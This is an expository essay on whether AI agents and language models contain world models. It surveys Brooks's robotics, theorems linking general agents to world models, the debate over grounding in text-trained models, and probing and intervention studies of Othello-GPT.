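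This also shows why Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model doesn't help here. A robot that followed it would push the door a few times to see what happened, but by then it would already have pressed a button. Kirsh thought reacting couldn't solve this kind of problem, since a wrong first move can't be undone.

The result is different for an agent whose goals must all be met at the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If the left lever opens a hatch more often than the right one, the agent should pull the left lever whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. This supports Brooks on simple reflexes, since a robot that only has to get the next step right doesn't need a predictive model.

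They also tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simpler set of goals than in the proof. The average error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10. It fell to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200. At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method therefore seems to work under looser conditions than the proof requires.

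However, Richens and colleagues designed these agents to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. The experiment shows that the method can extract a model from an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether an agent designed without a model would have one anyway.

### Does the agent use the model?

Suppose a woman at a racecourse always takes the better side of any bet you offer her. If you offered her enough bets, you could work out the odds on every horse. She must have learned something about the horses, but she may never have thought of a number. There may also be no single state in her brain that stands for a particular horse's chances, and the odds might exist only once you have worked them out from her choices.

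The theorem leaves the same gap, because it shows only that the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, determines a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, so the model may not be a representation in the ordinary sense. Bush and colleagues got evidence of use by intervening on their box-pushing agent's plans, and a list of an agent's choices can't provide that kind of evidence.

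An agent that had to handle every possible goal probably couldn't pass the test by looking up each one in a table. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so the table would soon be impossibly large. The agent must work out its answers from something more compact, and a model is the obvious candidate. But this is a plausibility argument that goes beyond the proof. The proof uses only about n goals for each transition, and the answers to those would fit in a table. Someone who knew the transition probabilities could fill it in, and the agent would only have to look up the answers.

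The goals in the proof are also peculiar. Hardly anyone needs a door to open at most 35 times out of 50, and an agent could be very useful while being very bad at this. Cifuentes partly answers this objection by showing that simpler choices are enough, at least for agents that don't choose at random. The agent chooses between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. Suppose it would rather bet on the door opening three times in a row than on its staying shut once, but wouldn't bet on its opening four times in a row. If the agent is perfect, then P³ ≥ 1 − P and P⁴ ≤ 1 − P, so P, the probability that the door opens, is between 0.68 and 0.72.

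Brooks's robots fall outside the theorem. Allen had three built-in behaviours and couldn't accept a new goal, let alone one with 101 parts, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem, nor is the theorem an objection to it. The theorem does count against Brooks's stronger view that his approach could explain all of human intelligence, if that view implies that people need no knowledge of their actions' consequences. People often take on new goals with many steps, although nobody has shown that they meet the theorem's standard. Even so, this knowledge could take any form, and could be spread over many partial models like Toto's map, which Brooks didn't object to.

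### When the agent can't see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent always knows the exact state of the world, which no real robot does. Cifuentes removed this assumption and also allowed agents to choose at random. For agents that do, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and green buttons would do at least half as well as the best possible agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

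The extended theorem holds even in a world where every state looks the same. In total darkness, for example, the robot can press a button and then wander at random, pushing at whatever is in front of it. Since there is no time limit, it will eventually push the door 50 times, though it will never know when it has. If it pressed the right button, it will probably achieve its goal without finding out. It only needs to know P, so that it can choose the right button at the start.

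This limits what the extension shows. A robot in total darkness could not have learned P from experience, so it would meet the theorem's conditions only if someone had built the knowledge in. Cifuentes also notes that the result can fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world. If everything looks the same whatever the agent does, every policy is equally good and the agent needs no knowledge. A penalty for taking too long might also break the proof, because wandering at random would no longer be the best method.

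Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume instead that the environment can return to its starting point repeatedly, so an outsider can recreate the same history and query the agent each time. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model of what it will observe next. The resets don't have to be exact, since getting close to the same situation adds only a small error. This result is probably more useful for robots, because a robot can learn what its sensors will show after each action even if it never learns the true state of the room.

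### How much does one goal require?

Brooks's robots had a few fixed goals, so it would help to know what an agent with a single goal must contain. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked this out for an agent that earns rewards for being in some states rather than others. In their notation n is the number of states, not the depth of a goal, and m is the number of actions. They proved that an optimal policy carries exactly

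n log₂ m

bits of information about the environment, whatever the rewards are, as long as they aren't the same in every state.

The argument starts with an observer who knows nothing about how the world works and considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. The agent has no memory and always sees the true state, so its policy assigns one action to each state. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ such policies. In almost every possible world, exactly one of them is best. Each policy is best in an equal share of the possible worlds, because swapping the effects of two actions in a given state turns a world where one is right into a world where the other is. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible worlds to one in mⁿ, an information gain of log(mⁿ) = n log m.

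For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, this comes to about 46 bits. A complete description of such an environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy carries about a fortieth of a bit per probability. The policy of an agent that performs one task perfectly may therefore reveal very little about its environment.

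The information doesn't have to come from learning either. Suppose a heating controller distinguishes three states, cold, comfortable and hot, and can turn the heater on or off. If its settings are the best possible, they carry three bits of information. That information can come from the engineer who wired it and knew what heaters do, so the controller needs no knowledge of its own. Allen's habit of turning away from nearby objects carries information in the same way, because it would be a bad one in a world where turning away caused collisions. Brooks could accept all of this. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes inside the agent.

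Their result also covers agents that look only one step ahead, provided they might start in any state, but it is still compatible with the theorem about immediate goals. An optimal agent's choice reveals that the left lever works better than the right one, which is a fact about the world, but it doesn't reveal how often either lever works.

### Beliefs and the observer

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) present a version of Conant and Ashby's claim that is true of every good regulator. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from at least some starting conditions, things stay acceptable forever. An observer can then interpret each of the agent's internal states as a belief that the environment is in one of the conditions that can occur alongside that state.

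For example, suppose a thermostat turns the furnace on when the room cools to 20 degrees and off when it warms to 24, and the temperature drifts one degree further each time before reversing. The room is then between 19 and 24 degrees while the furnace is on, and between 20 and 25 while it is off. The observer can interpret the switch's two positions as beliefs that the room is in these ranges. When the switch flips, the new belief is one that a sensible person could hold after the same reading, though the person might remember more detail. The thermostat's goal is to keep the room between 19 and 25 degrees, and both beliefs imply that it is succeeding.

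Virgo and colleagues proved that every good regulator can be interpreted this way, but they admit that the interpretation may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, holds a door open but has no internal states to switch between, so its "belief" about the door never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Many simple robots fall in between.

The observer must also choose, among other things, where the agent ends and the environment begins, and what the agent is trying to do. Another observer could choose differently and attribute different beliefs to the same machine. This is close to Brooks's remark that representations exist only in the eye or mind of the observer, but Virgo and colleagues add that the patterns making an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

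Their theorem can't show that Brooks was wrong to build robots without models, because an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that fit its goal. Saying that a doorstop has such beliefs is another way of saying that it holds the door open. The fruit fly's compass is different, because when experimenters moved the bump of activity, the fly changed course. They chose to describe the bump as a heading, but the fly's turn didn't depend on their description.

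## Can a system trained only on text represent the world, and who now says so?

The agents in these theorems act on an environment and see what happens. A language model does neither in the main stage of its training, when it only learns to predict how text written by people will continue. Some researchers and philosophers conclude that it can't represent the world the text describes. Others think a network can infer much about the world from the evidence in people's writing. The field "remains deeply divided" on the related question of whether such models understand language, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

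### The dictionary and the octopus

The best-known argument against language models began as an argument against symbolic AI. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already spoke another language might manage it with difficulty. Codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts, because they know a language and a good deal about the world. But for someone with no language, every definition would lead only to more meaningless shapes. Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in this position, because the meaning of its symbols comes from the people who interpret them.

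His remedy was to start with the senses. A system would store likenesses of what its sensors pick up, learn which features distinguish horses from donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to the right category. Once it had enough such names, it could learn others from descriptions, such as "a foal is a young horse". Harnad suggested neural networks for learning the categories, but a network that learns only from text skips the step meant to connect words to things. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do without that connection. He suggests that regularities in language itself, which emerge only in enormous amounts of text, may help make up for its absence.

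Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They define the form of language as anything observable about it, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and what people use them to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. Each pair in M joins an expression to something a speaker could mean by it. "Open the window!", for example, is paired with the wish to have an actual window opened, and a listener who understands the words can work out that wish from them. Bender and Koller argue that meaning always connects words to something outside language, that a language model's training data contains only form, and that form alone doesn't provide enough evidence to learn the connection. If they are right, a model can't learn what words mean from any amount of text.

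Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It manages small talk, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only repeat the sort of praise B used to give. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and the octopus can't help. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

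Bender and Koller's octopus story has failed as a prediction about language models, because today's models give sensible advice about bears and coconut catapults. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) had already noticed this in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, and in their version A might never find out about the switch. The octopus still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, so one can still deny that it knows what "coconut" means. But Bender and Koller had expected its ignorance to show in its messages. If it doesn't, conversation can't reveal whether a system has learned meaning, and their argument can't rely on that evidence.

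Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub and then asking it to run a program. They think it would fail, because the code doesn't show what programs do. A colleague pointed out that programmers often publish their code with tests, which list inputs and the correct outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from such tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. This condition seems unnecessary. A test is text like any other, and a network that has to predict the "81" in a line stating that the square of 9 is 81 will do better if it can square numbers. Ordinary English also has many passages that describe an action and then its result, such as recipes and accident reports.

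The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine but without any reference to meaning. They argue that the coherence of the output comes from its readers, who assume that someone meant something by it because that is how they interpret language in general.

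Part of their evidence was that models sometimes passed tests of understanding by exploiting accidental clues. BERT, for example, did remarkably well on a test of following arguments. Other researchers then added negated versions of the questions, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, and BERT did no better than chance. This is good evidence that BERT relied on surface statistics in that test, but we can infer little from it about later models, or even about what else BERT had learned.

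### Meaning and internal structure

Bender, Gebru and colleagues also wrote that a language model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the world". This is a different claim from the one about meaning. A guidebook to Paris contains meaningful sentences but has no internal states that it uses, while a Roomba with a map has a model of the house but no language. So a language model could produce meaningful text without a world model, or have a world model without understanding language.

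Suppose the octopus had worked out from the messages that the islands contain about forty kinds of thing, and had learned which float, which can hold others together and which break when they fall. It would have a model of how the islands work and could even design a better catapult, but it still might not recognize a coconut that drifted past. Bender and Koller's argument, if it succeeds, shows only that the octopus doesn't know what the words are about, not that it lacks such a model.

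"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that a language model's text can't be grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine can't share thoughts. This is a reason to doubt that a model intends to communicate, but not that it keeps track of who is in which room while it continues a detective story. Bender and Koller were more cautious a year earlier. They allowed that BERT had probably learned something about meaning, in the way that syntax captures something about it, and called what it had learned a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning.

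Millière and Buckner criticize a common argument, which they call the redescription fallacy, that tries to settle the question of a language model's internal structure by saying that the model only predicts the next word. They object that this leaves out the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, which rewards things other than prediction. They also object that it treats the training goal as a complete description of what the trained system does. Natural selection favors flies that leave more offspring, and some flies evolved an internal compass because it helps them to know which way they are facing. Similarly, a network might predict text about chess by keeping track of the board.

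But predicting text might not require representing the world. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held conversations by looking up every input in a gigantic table of replies. Such a machine would predict text perfectly without tracking anything. Language models don't work like that, since they produce passages that appear nowhere in their training data and can memorize only a limited amount. A more careful sceptic says that they fill in the gaps between examples they have seen and do badly on problems that are truly unfamiliar. This might be true, but researchers have to test the models or look inside them to find out, because nobody can deduce it from the fact that the models predict the next word.

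### Borrowed reference

The simplest reply to the octopus argument is that people also use words for things they have never encountered. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium and couldn't recognize it, but we can still refer to it. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained this with a chain of use. Someone names a thing, others learn the name from them, and the name keeps its reference as it passes from person to person, even if some of them know almost nothing about the thing.

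Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model could be another link in the chain of speakers that connects a name to its bearer. In their example, Lucy has picked up the name of the mathematician Peano from other people. Her only belief about him is false, but she still refers to him when she says "Peano". A language model's input is just text, but the texts have "natural histories" that lead back to people who did know Peano.

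Critics reply that a chain of this kind needs intentions. Kripke thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Otherwise someone could hear about Napoleon, give the name to a pet, and still be referring to the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) adds that Lucy's ignorance doesn't remove this requirement, since she can intend to talk about Peano while knowing nothing about him.

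Millière and Buckner report that several philosophers have tried to do without the intention. Koch argues that a language model's design can replace it, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough, and points out that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily. Lederman and Mahowald treat language models as a cultural technology, like a library. On their view, which they call bibliotechnism, a model's sentences inherit their meaning from the people who wrote the training text, much as a photocopy of a letter means what the letter means.

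The view that a language model is like a library has trouble explaining new names. A model can draw a face out of punctuation marks, make up a name for one of the face's parts, and then use that name consistently. Nobody in the training data used that name for that part, so the model can't have inherited its meaning from them. Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model may have intentions after all, if attributing them to it is the most practical way to explain its behaviour. This is a large concession, because a system with its own intentions is not much like a library. Pepp suggests instead that a model may have a more primitive ability to have a particular object in mind.

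Borrowed reference is a good answer to the claim that a language model's words are meaningless. But it is nearly useless for deciding whether the model represents the world, because a photocopier can also pass on a chain of use. Borrowed reference explains what the octopus's word "coconut" refers to, but not what, if anything, the octopus has worked out about coconuts.

### A web of concepts

Another reply bears more directly on internal structure. According to conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning depends on its connections to other words and on the inferences people make with it. Someone who knows that bachelors are unmarried men has learned part of what "bachelor" means without meeting one. Piantadosi and Hill argue that language models can learn these roles from text. They point out that many meaningful terms, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", have no clear object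 in the world to refer to. The meanings of "and" and "but" may consist entirely of their roles.

The main difficulty is that many webs of concepts are equally coherent. A map of Middle-earth is as coherent as a map of France, and nothing in the maps shows which country exists. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that something else has to connect at least part of the web to the actual world. Another worry is that if a word's meaning depends on all its connections, changing any belief changes the meaning of every word. Block's version of the theory also required connections to sensory input and behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense.

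Researchers have found that a model's internal states can be arranged like the things its words refer to. The state for "violet" might be near the one for "purple", for example, just as the colours are similar. Perhaps this likeness makes the states represent colours, but Williams (2025) warns in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that it isn't enough on its own. It could be a coincidence, since almost any two structures match in some way. It could also be a by-product of how people use words. Because violet and purple are similar, people use their names in similar sentences, so a model that tracked only word use would still end up with a rough likeness of the colours.

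To rule this out, one would have to show that the model succeeds at some task because its states match the colours, and not just because they match the words. The same requirement separates a map someone navigates by from one that merely resembles a city. It is harder to meet for a system whose tasks all begin and end with text, but Williams still thinks some text-only models might meet it.

### What later training adds

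Coelho Mollo and Millière think the missing connection comes from a model's history. They first point out that "grounding" has at least five meanings. It can mean connecting a representation to the thing it is about, to sights and movements, to other words, to facts in a database, or to what another speaker has in mind. Only the first solves the dictionary problem, because the other four connect one representation to another, whose own connection to the world also needs explaining.

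This applies even to Harnad's remedy. Linking the word "horse" to a stored picture of a horse helps only if the picture is about horses. Harnad did think that horses cause the pictures in the right way, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. But then the causal connection makes the picture, and so the word, about horses, and a causal connection need not involve vision.

Coelho Mollo and Millière support this with a thought experiment. Suppose millions of people had implants from birth that recorded everything they saw, heard and did, and engineers trained a network to predict the next few seconds of such a recording from the seconds before. The network would capture how words go with sights and movements in far more detail than any language model does. Yet it would have no more direct contact with the world than a language model has, since it too would learn only from records that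 people had produced by living in the world. The recordings differ from text only in how much information about the world they contain.

Text carries such information because people write about things they have perceived, often in the order that events happened. Williams doubts that the link is tight enough. People often use the word "coconut" when there is no coconut nearby, since they also talk about absent, future and imaginary things. This is a problem if a state is supposed to indicate that a coconut is present, but less so for lasting facts, such as that coconuts grow on palms, which writers get right whether or not they can see one.

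A representation must be capable of error, so carrying information isn't enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training helps meet this requirement. People rank a model's answers, usually judging them partly by truthfulness. Developers train a separate network to predict the rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with that network. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the model's internal states are retained partly because they help it produce true answers, which gives those states the function of tracking how things are.

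Training a model to be truthful changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose a network trained only to predict text is continuing a forum post whose careless author is about to write that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If the network predicts "Sydney", it has done what its training rewarded. A model trained to be truthful that tells a user the same thing has failed at something it is supposed to do. On this account, it has misrepresented Australia, not just made a bad guess about text.

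Against this, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they aren't claiming models understand anything. But it is still worth knowing whether internal states can be about the world, and that is the part of the question that bears on world models.

A more serious objection is that the people who rank answers reward what seems true to them. If they share a mistake, they reward the model for repeating it, so perhaps its states only have the function of tracking what people will approve of. This objection is weaker when developers train a model on problems with checkable answers, such as writing programs that must pass tests, because the reward then depends on what the program does rather than on anyone's opinion.

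A model may also not need later training to acquire this kind of function. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that prediction by itself gives a network only functions to do with words. But if a state helped the network predict text because it tracked where cities are, one could say that the state's function is to track those locations, just as the function of the fly's compass is to track the fly's heading, not to produce offspring. The forum post complicates this, because the network also has to track what careless people believe. It would predict best if it could distinguish those beliefs from where the cities actually are.

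Whichever of these views is right, the octopus no longer represents chatbots well. Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text. They say it doesn't apply to a system that also learns from reading-comprehension tests, because those tests contain information about how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs. Current chatbots have had a great deal of further training, and many take images. *Understanding AI* (2024) goes further and argues that language models already understand language in an elementary sense.

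### How the camps were rearranged

Brooks believed that intelligence needs a body but not a central model of the world. Many people today agree that it needs a body but think it also needs such a model.

According to Fenoglio's summary in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun thinks that language models lack grounding, planning and interaction with the physical world, and that AI should be built around world models and embodied learning. He therefore agrees with Brooks about sensing and acting, and with Craik about the small-scale model in the head. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also think world models are essential, according to Quanta Magazine. To get one, LeCun wants an entirely new kind of network, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a world model will form by itself if a network learns from enough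 video, simulation and other material besides text.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, make the common objection that training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, not for learning how actions change its surroundings. They accept that language models have some internal structure, including states for objects and their positions, but argue that nothing in the training forces this structure to be consistent or to change correctly when something happens. They add that text is an incomplete record. "The cup is on the table" is true of countless arrangements of cups and tables, so a reader can't recover the exact scene from it. That is true, but human readers can't either, and they still form a useful idea of the scene.

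Alaswad and colleagues also invented a game, described its rules in English and turned the rules into a simulator. Agents trained in the simulator won about 79% of their games, while language models working from text won 11%. The comparison is hardly fair to the language models, since the agents had practised and could read the state of the game directly. The experiment even gives some support to the view that a system trained only on text can represent the world, because the simulator came from the written rules, which contained everything needed to model the game.

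LeCun and others who want "world models" disagree with Brooks less than the phrase suggests. Brooks mainly criticized models that programmers built by hand, so much of his criticism would not apply to a network that learned its own model from video. But he also objected to planning inside a central model before acting, and they do disagree with him about that.

Bender's position differs from LeCun's, despite a superficial resemblance. LeCun thinks language models lack something engineers could supply. Bender and Koller are mainly concerned with communication between people, and they appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it, and English-learning babies picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from recordings. Bender and Koller infer that learning a language depends on attending to the same things as someone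 else. This is close to Brooks's view that symbols mean nothing to an agent that doesn't perceive the world and take part in it, so there is real continuity with the 1980s here. But how children learn is weak evidence about machines, since language models have learned to write fluent German from text alone.

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell took a related view before ChatGPT existed. In a passage that *Understanding AI* quotes, she wrote of a "meaning barrier" because AI systems didn't capture the rich meanings that people bring to perception, language and reasoning. Her criticism is about understanding and leaves open how much structure a system might contain.

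On the other side, Quanta Magazine reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah found it obvious that language models contain something like Craik's small-scale model. Hinton helped develop modern neural networks, Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and Olah is known for studying the inner workings of trained networks. Their view also has roots in the 1980s, but in connectionism rather than symbolic AI. Hinton was one of the leading connectionists, who hoped that representations would arise by themselves. Brooks didn't share that hope. The three agree with the builders of SHRDLU that an intelligent system has a model of the world, but disagree with them about where the model comes from and what it is made of.

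Another group thinks the search is irrelevant. Fenoglio argues that no internal state could amount to meaning, because meaning depends on people holding one another responsible for what they say. If an engineer declares a bridge safe and it collapses, others can demand her reasons and stop trusting her word. A language model can produce the same sentence, but the person who relies on it has to answer for the consequences. On this view, a more capable model is no closer to meaning anything, and Fenoglio acknowledges that no behaviour could show otherwise. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine the kind of standing the engineer has.

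Fenoglio traces this position back to Dreyfus and Brooks, who also denied that representation was the key to intelligence. The link to Dreyfus is fairly close, since he and Fenoglio both think that meaning belongs to shared human practices. The link to Brooks is mostly a resemblance. Brooks wanted experiments to decide whether he was right, but Fenoglio's claim doesn't depend on any experiment and could be true even if a language model contained a perfect model of the world.

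## What have researchers found inside models trained on games and text?

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a network can represent a world when its only data are sequences of symbols. They trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the kind used in language models, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change the colour of discs several squares away, and a list of moves doesn't explicitly give the colour of each disc.

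Othello-GPT received each game as a string of up to 60 tokens, each naming the square where a player placed a disc, such as C5. Nothing in its design or input indicated that C5 is next to D5, or that there is a board at all. Its only task was to predict the next move. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games in which both sides made random legal moves. On new games, the move that the championship version rated most probable was illegal 5.17% of the time. The rate was 0.01% for the version trained on random games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they trained another version without any of the games that open at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its most probable move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

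They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misread more than 20% of squares. A slightly more powerful probe, a small neural network, misread only 1.7% for the version trained on random games. The same kind of probe misread about 26% of squares on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't simply working out the board from the moves by itself.

### Changing one disc

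To see how they tested whether Othello-GPT uses this information, suppose Black opens at C5. (Letters number the rows from the top, and digits number the columns from the left.) Black now has discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, White has one on E4, and White can legally play C4, C6 or E6. The probe reads this board off the activations partway through the network. The researchers then adjust the activations until the probe reads D5 as white, by repeating the step

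x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the step size. The list of moves is unchanged, so it still implies that D5 is black.

On the altered board, White could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but no longer C6. If the network's predictions depend on the board that the probe reads, these should now be its five most probable moves. If the probe has found only a by-product, the predictions should not change.

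Li and colleagues ran 2,000 tests of this kind. Half of the altered boards could have come up in a legal game, and half, like the one in the example, could not. For each board, the researchers counted two kinds of error: illegal moves among the network's top predictions and legal moves missing from them. The original predictions averaged more than 2.5 errors per altered board. After the intervention, the average was 0.12 for the possible boards and 0.06 for the impossible ones. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so a board with any errors has at least two. The network was therefore exactly right on at least 94% of the possible boards and 97% of the impossible ones. The impossible boards are the stronger evidence, because they could not have appeared in any game in the training data.

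The intervention has to cover several layers. In one case, the researchers changed the represented colour of C4 and the next layer changed it back, probably because that layer also draws on information from earlier moves. When they repeated the change in later layers, the correction stopped.

So Othello-GPT represents the state of the board in the full sense, because its activations carry information about the board and the network uses that information to predict moves.

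### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT's code for the board was simpler than it had seemed. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The direction in activation space that corresponds to black on one turn therefore corresponds to white on the next, which is why linear probes for black and white had failed. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

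This made the intervention much simpler too. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's direction for "mine" on that square to the activations. The average error was 0.10, about the same as with the older method. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty", with an average error of 0.02.

Othello-GPT's code resembles the one Agre and Chapman built into Pengi. Pengi's *the bee that is chasing me* identifies a bee by its relation to the player, and Othello-GPT's "mine" identifies a disc in the same way. Agre and Chapman designed their code by hand, but Othello-GPT learned its code in training, presumably because the rules are the same for both players and a network that ignores colour only has to learn them once.

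Brooks doubted that representations would arise spontaneously in networks, and he thought they existed only in the mind of the observer. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to both views. Nobody designed its internal board, and changing that board changes its predictions. The observer still matters in that researchers have to decide what to look for. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, as the search for black and white discs did.

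But Brooks doubted representations mainly because he thought they were unnecessary, and the evidence against that claim is weaker. Othello-GPT gets only the moves and can't see the board, so it can't use the world as its own model. Pengi could always see its whole screen and needed no internal record of it. Othello-GPT is more like the blind navigation agents that built maps of houses. Both support the defenders of representation on the problems they cared about most, where the relevant facts are out of sight.

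### How the network works out the board

A person following a game from a list of moves would update the board after each one. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. A commenter on one report about the network explained that it finishes computing an earlier board at too late a layer to use that board in computing the current one, so it has to rely on partly computed boards.

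*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the network combines many local rules of thumb. For example, if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 in the same column are both occupied, the network shifts its record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often but not always right, because B4 or C4 may already be "mine". When the rule is wrong, the network takes more layers to reach the correct board. Some units seem to respond mainly to the number of moves so far, which is useful because edge and corner squares are more likely to be playable late in the game.

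The network uses similar rules to turn the board into predictions. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and Lin and colleagues found units that reliably detect about three quarters of them. Each unit responds only to patterns that permit one particular move. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but they thought it probably doesn't.

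Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked this more systematically. Using at most four yes-or-no questions about the board for each unit, they could predict well the activity of 913 of the 2,048 units in the sixth of the eight layers. They then switched off the units that seemed to detect a particular pattern that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell almost to zero in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 0.8% of those where a different pattern did. The effect was specific to the pattern but far from complete, so the network must have other ways of finding the same moves.

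Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. With few empty squares left, a shortcut may be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has the player's own discs around it. Interventions on the model's representation of the board worked almost as well late in the game as overall, so the representation still matters then.

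The heuristics are evidence against a tidy simulator inside the network, but not against the claim that it represents the board. They explain how the network works out the board state and what it does next, and editing that state inside the network still changes its predicted moves accordingly. Brooks thought a robot should be organized in roughly this way, as a set of local rules with no central reasoner, but the network's rules also build and use a shared record of the whole board.

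The quality of the record depends on the training data. For the championship version, the best probe still made errors on 9.4% of squares. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that when two openings lead to the same board, a network trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening and reject it after the other. The network also produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

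In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello training with seven different networks. After 2,000 random games, versions with no earlier training on language made illegal moves 36% to 74% of the time. After the full set of about 20 million games, all seven did so less than 0.1% of the time, although they did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. Earlier training on ordinary language didn't help and sometimes hurt. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a way to convert one network's activations into another's, and found that the networks had learned very similar features of the board.

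The researchers consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes, and a counterexample to the claim that a system can't connect symbols to anything by learning from symbols alone. It shows that the result isn't a quirk of one design. But networks that learn from the same games might end up alike because they pick up the same statistics, so the interventions remain the better evidence that a network uses its internal representation of the board.

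### One board and several sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of games to separate a network's record of the board from its grasp of how moves change it. One mixture combined ordinary Othello with a variant in which a move flips only the discs at the two ends of a captured line. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

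The mixed network represented the boards of both games in largely the same way. A probe trained on one game could change the network's predictions in the other almost as well as that second game's own probe. The codes for the two games differed mainly for squares on which the games were likely to disagree. In another mixture, the researchers scrambled the names of the squares, so that a token stood for a different square in each version. The two codes looked unrelated at first but became nearly identical after a rotation, with a similarity of 0.98 compared with 0.68 for shuffled codes. The network had therefore learned the structure of the game separately from the names of the squares.

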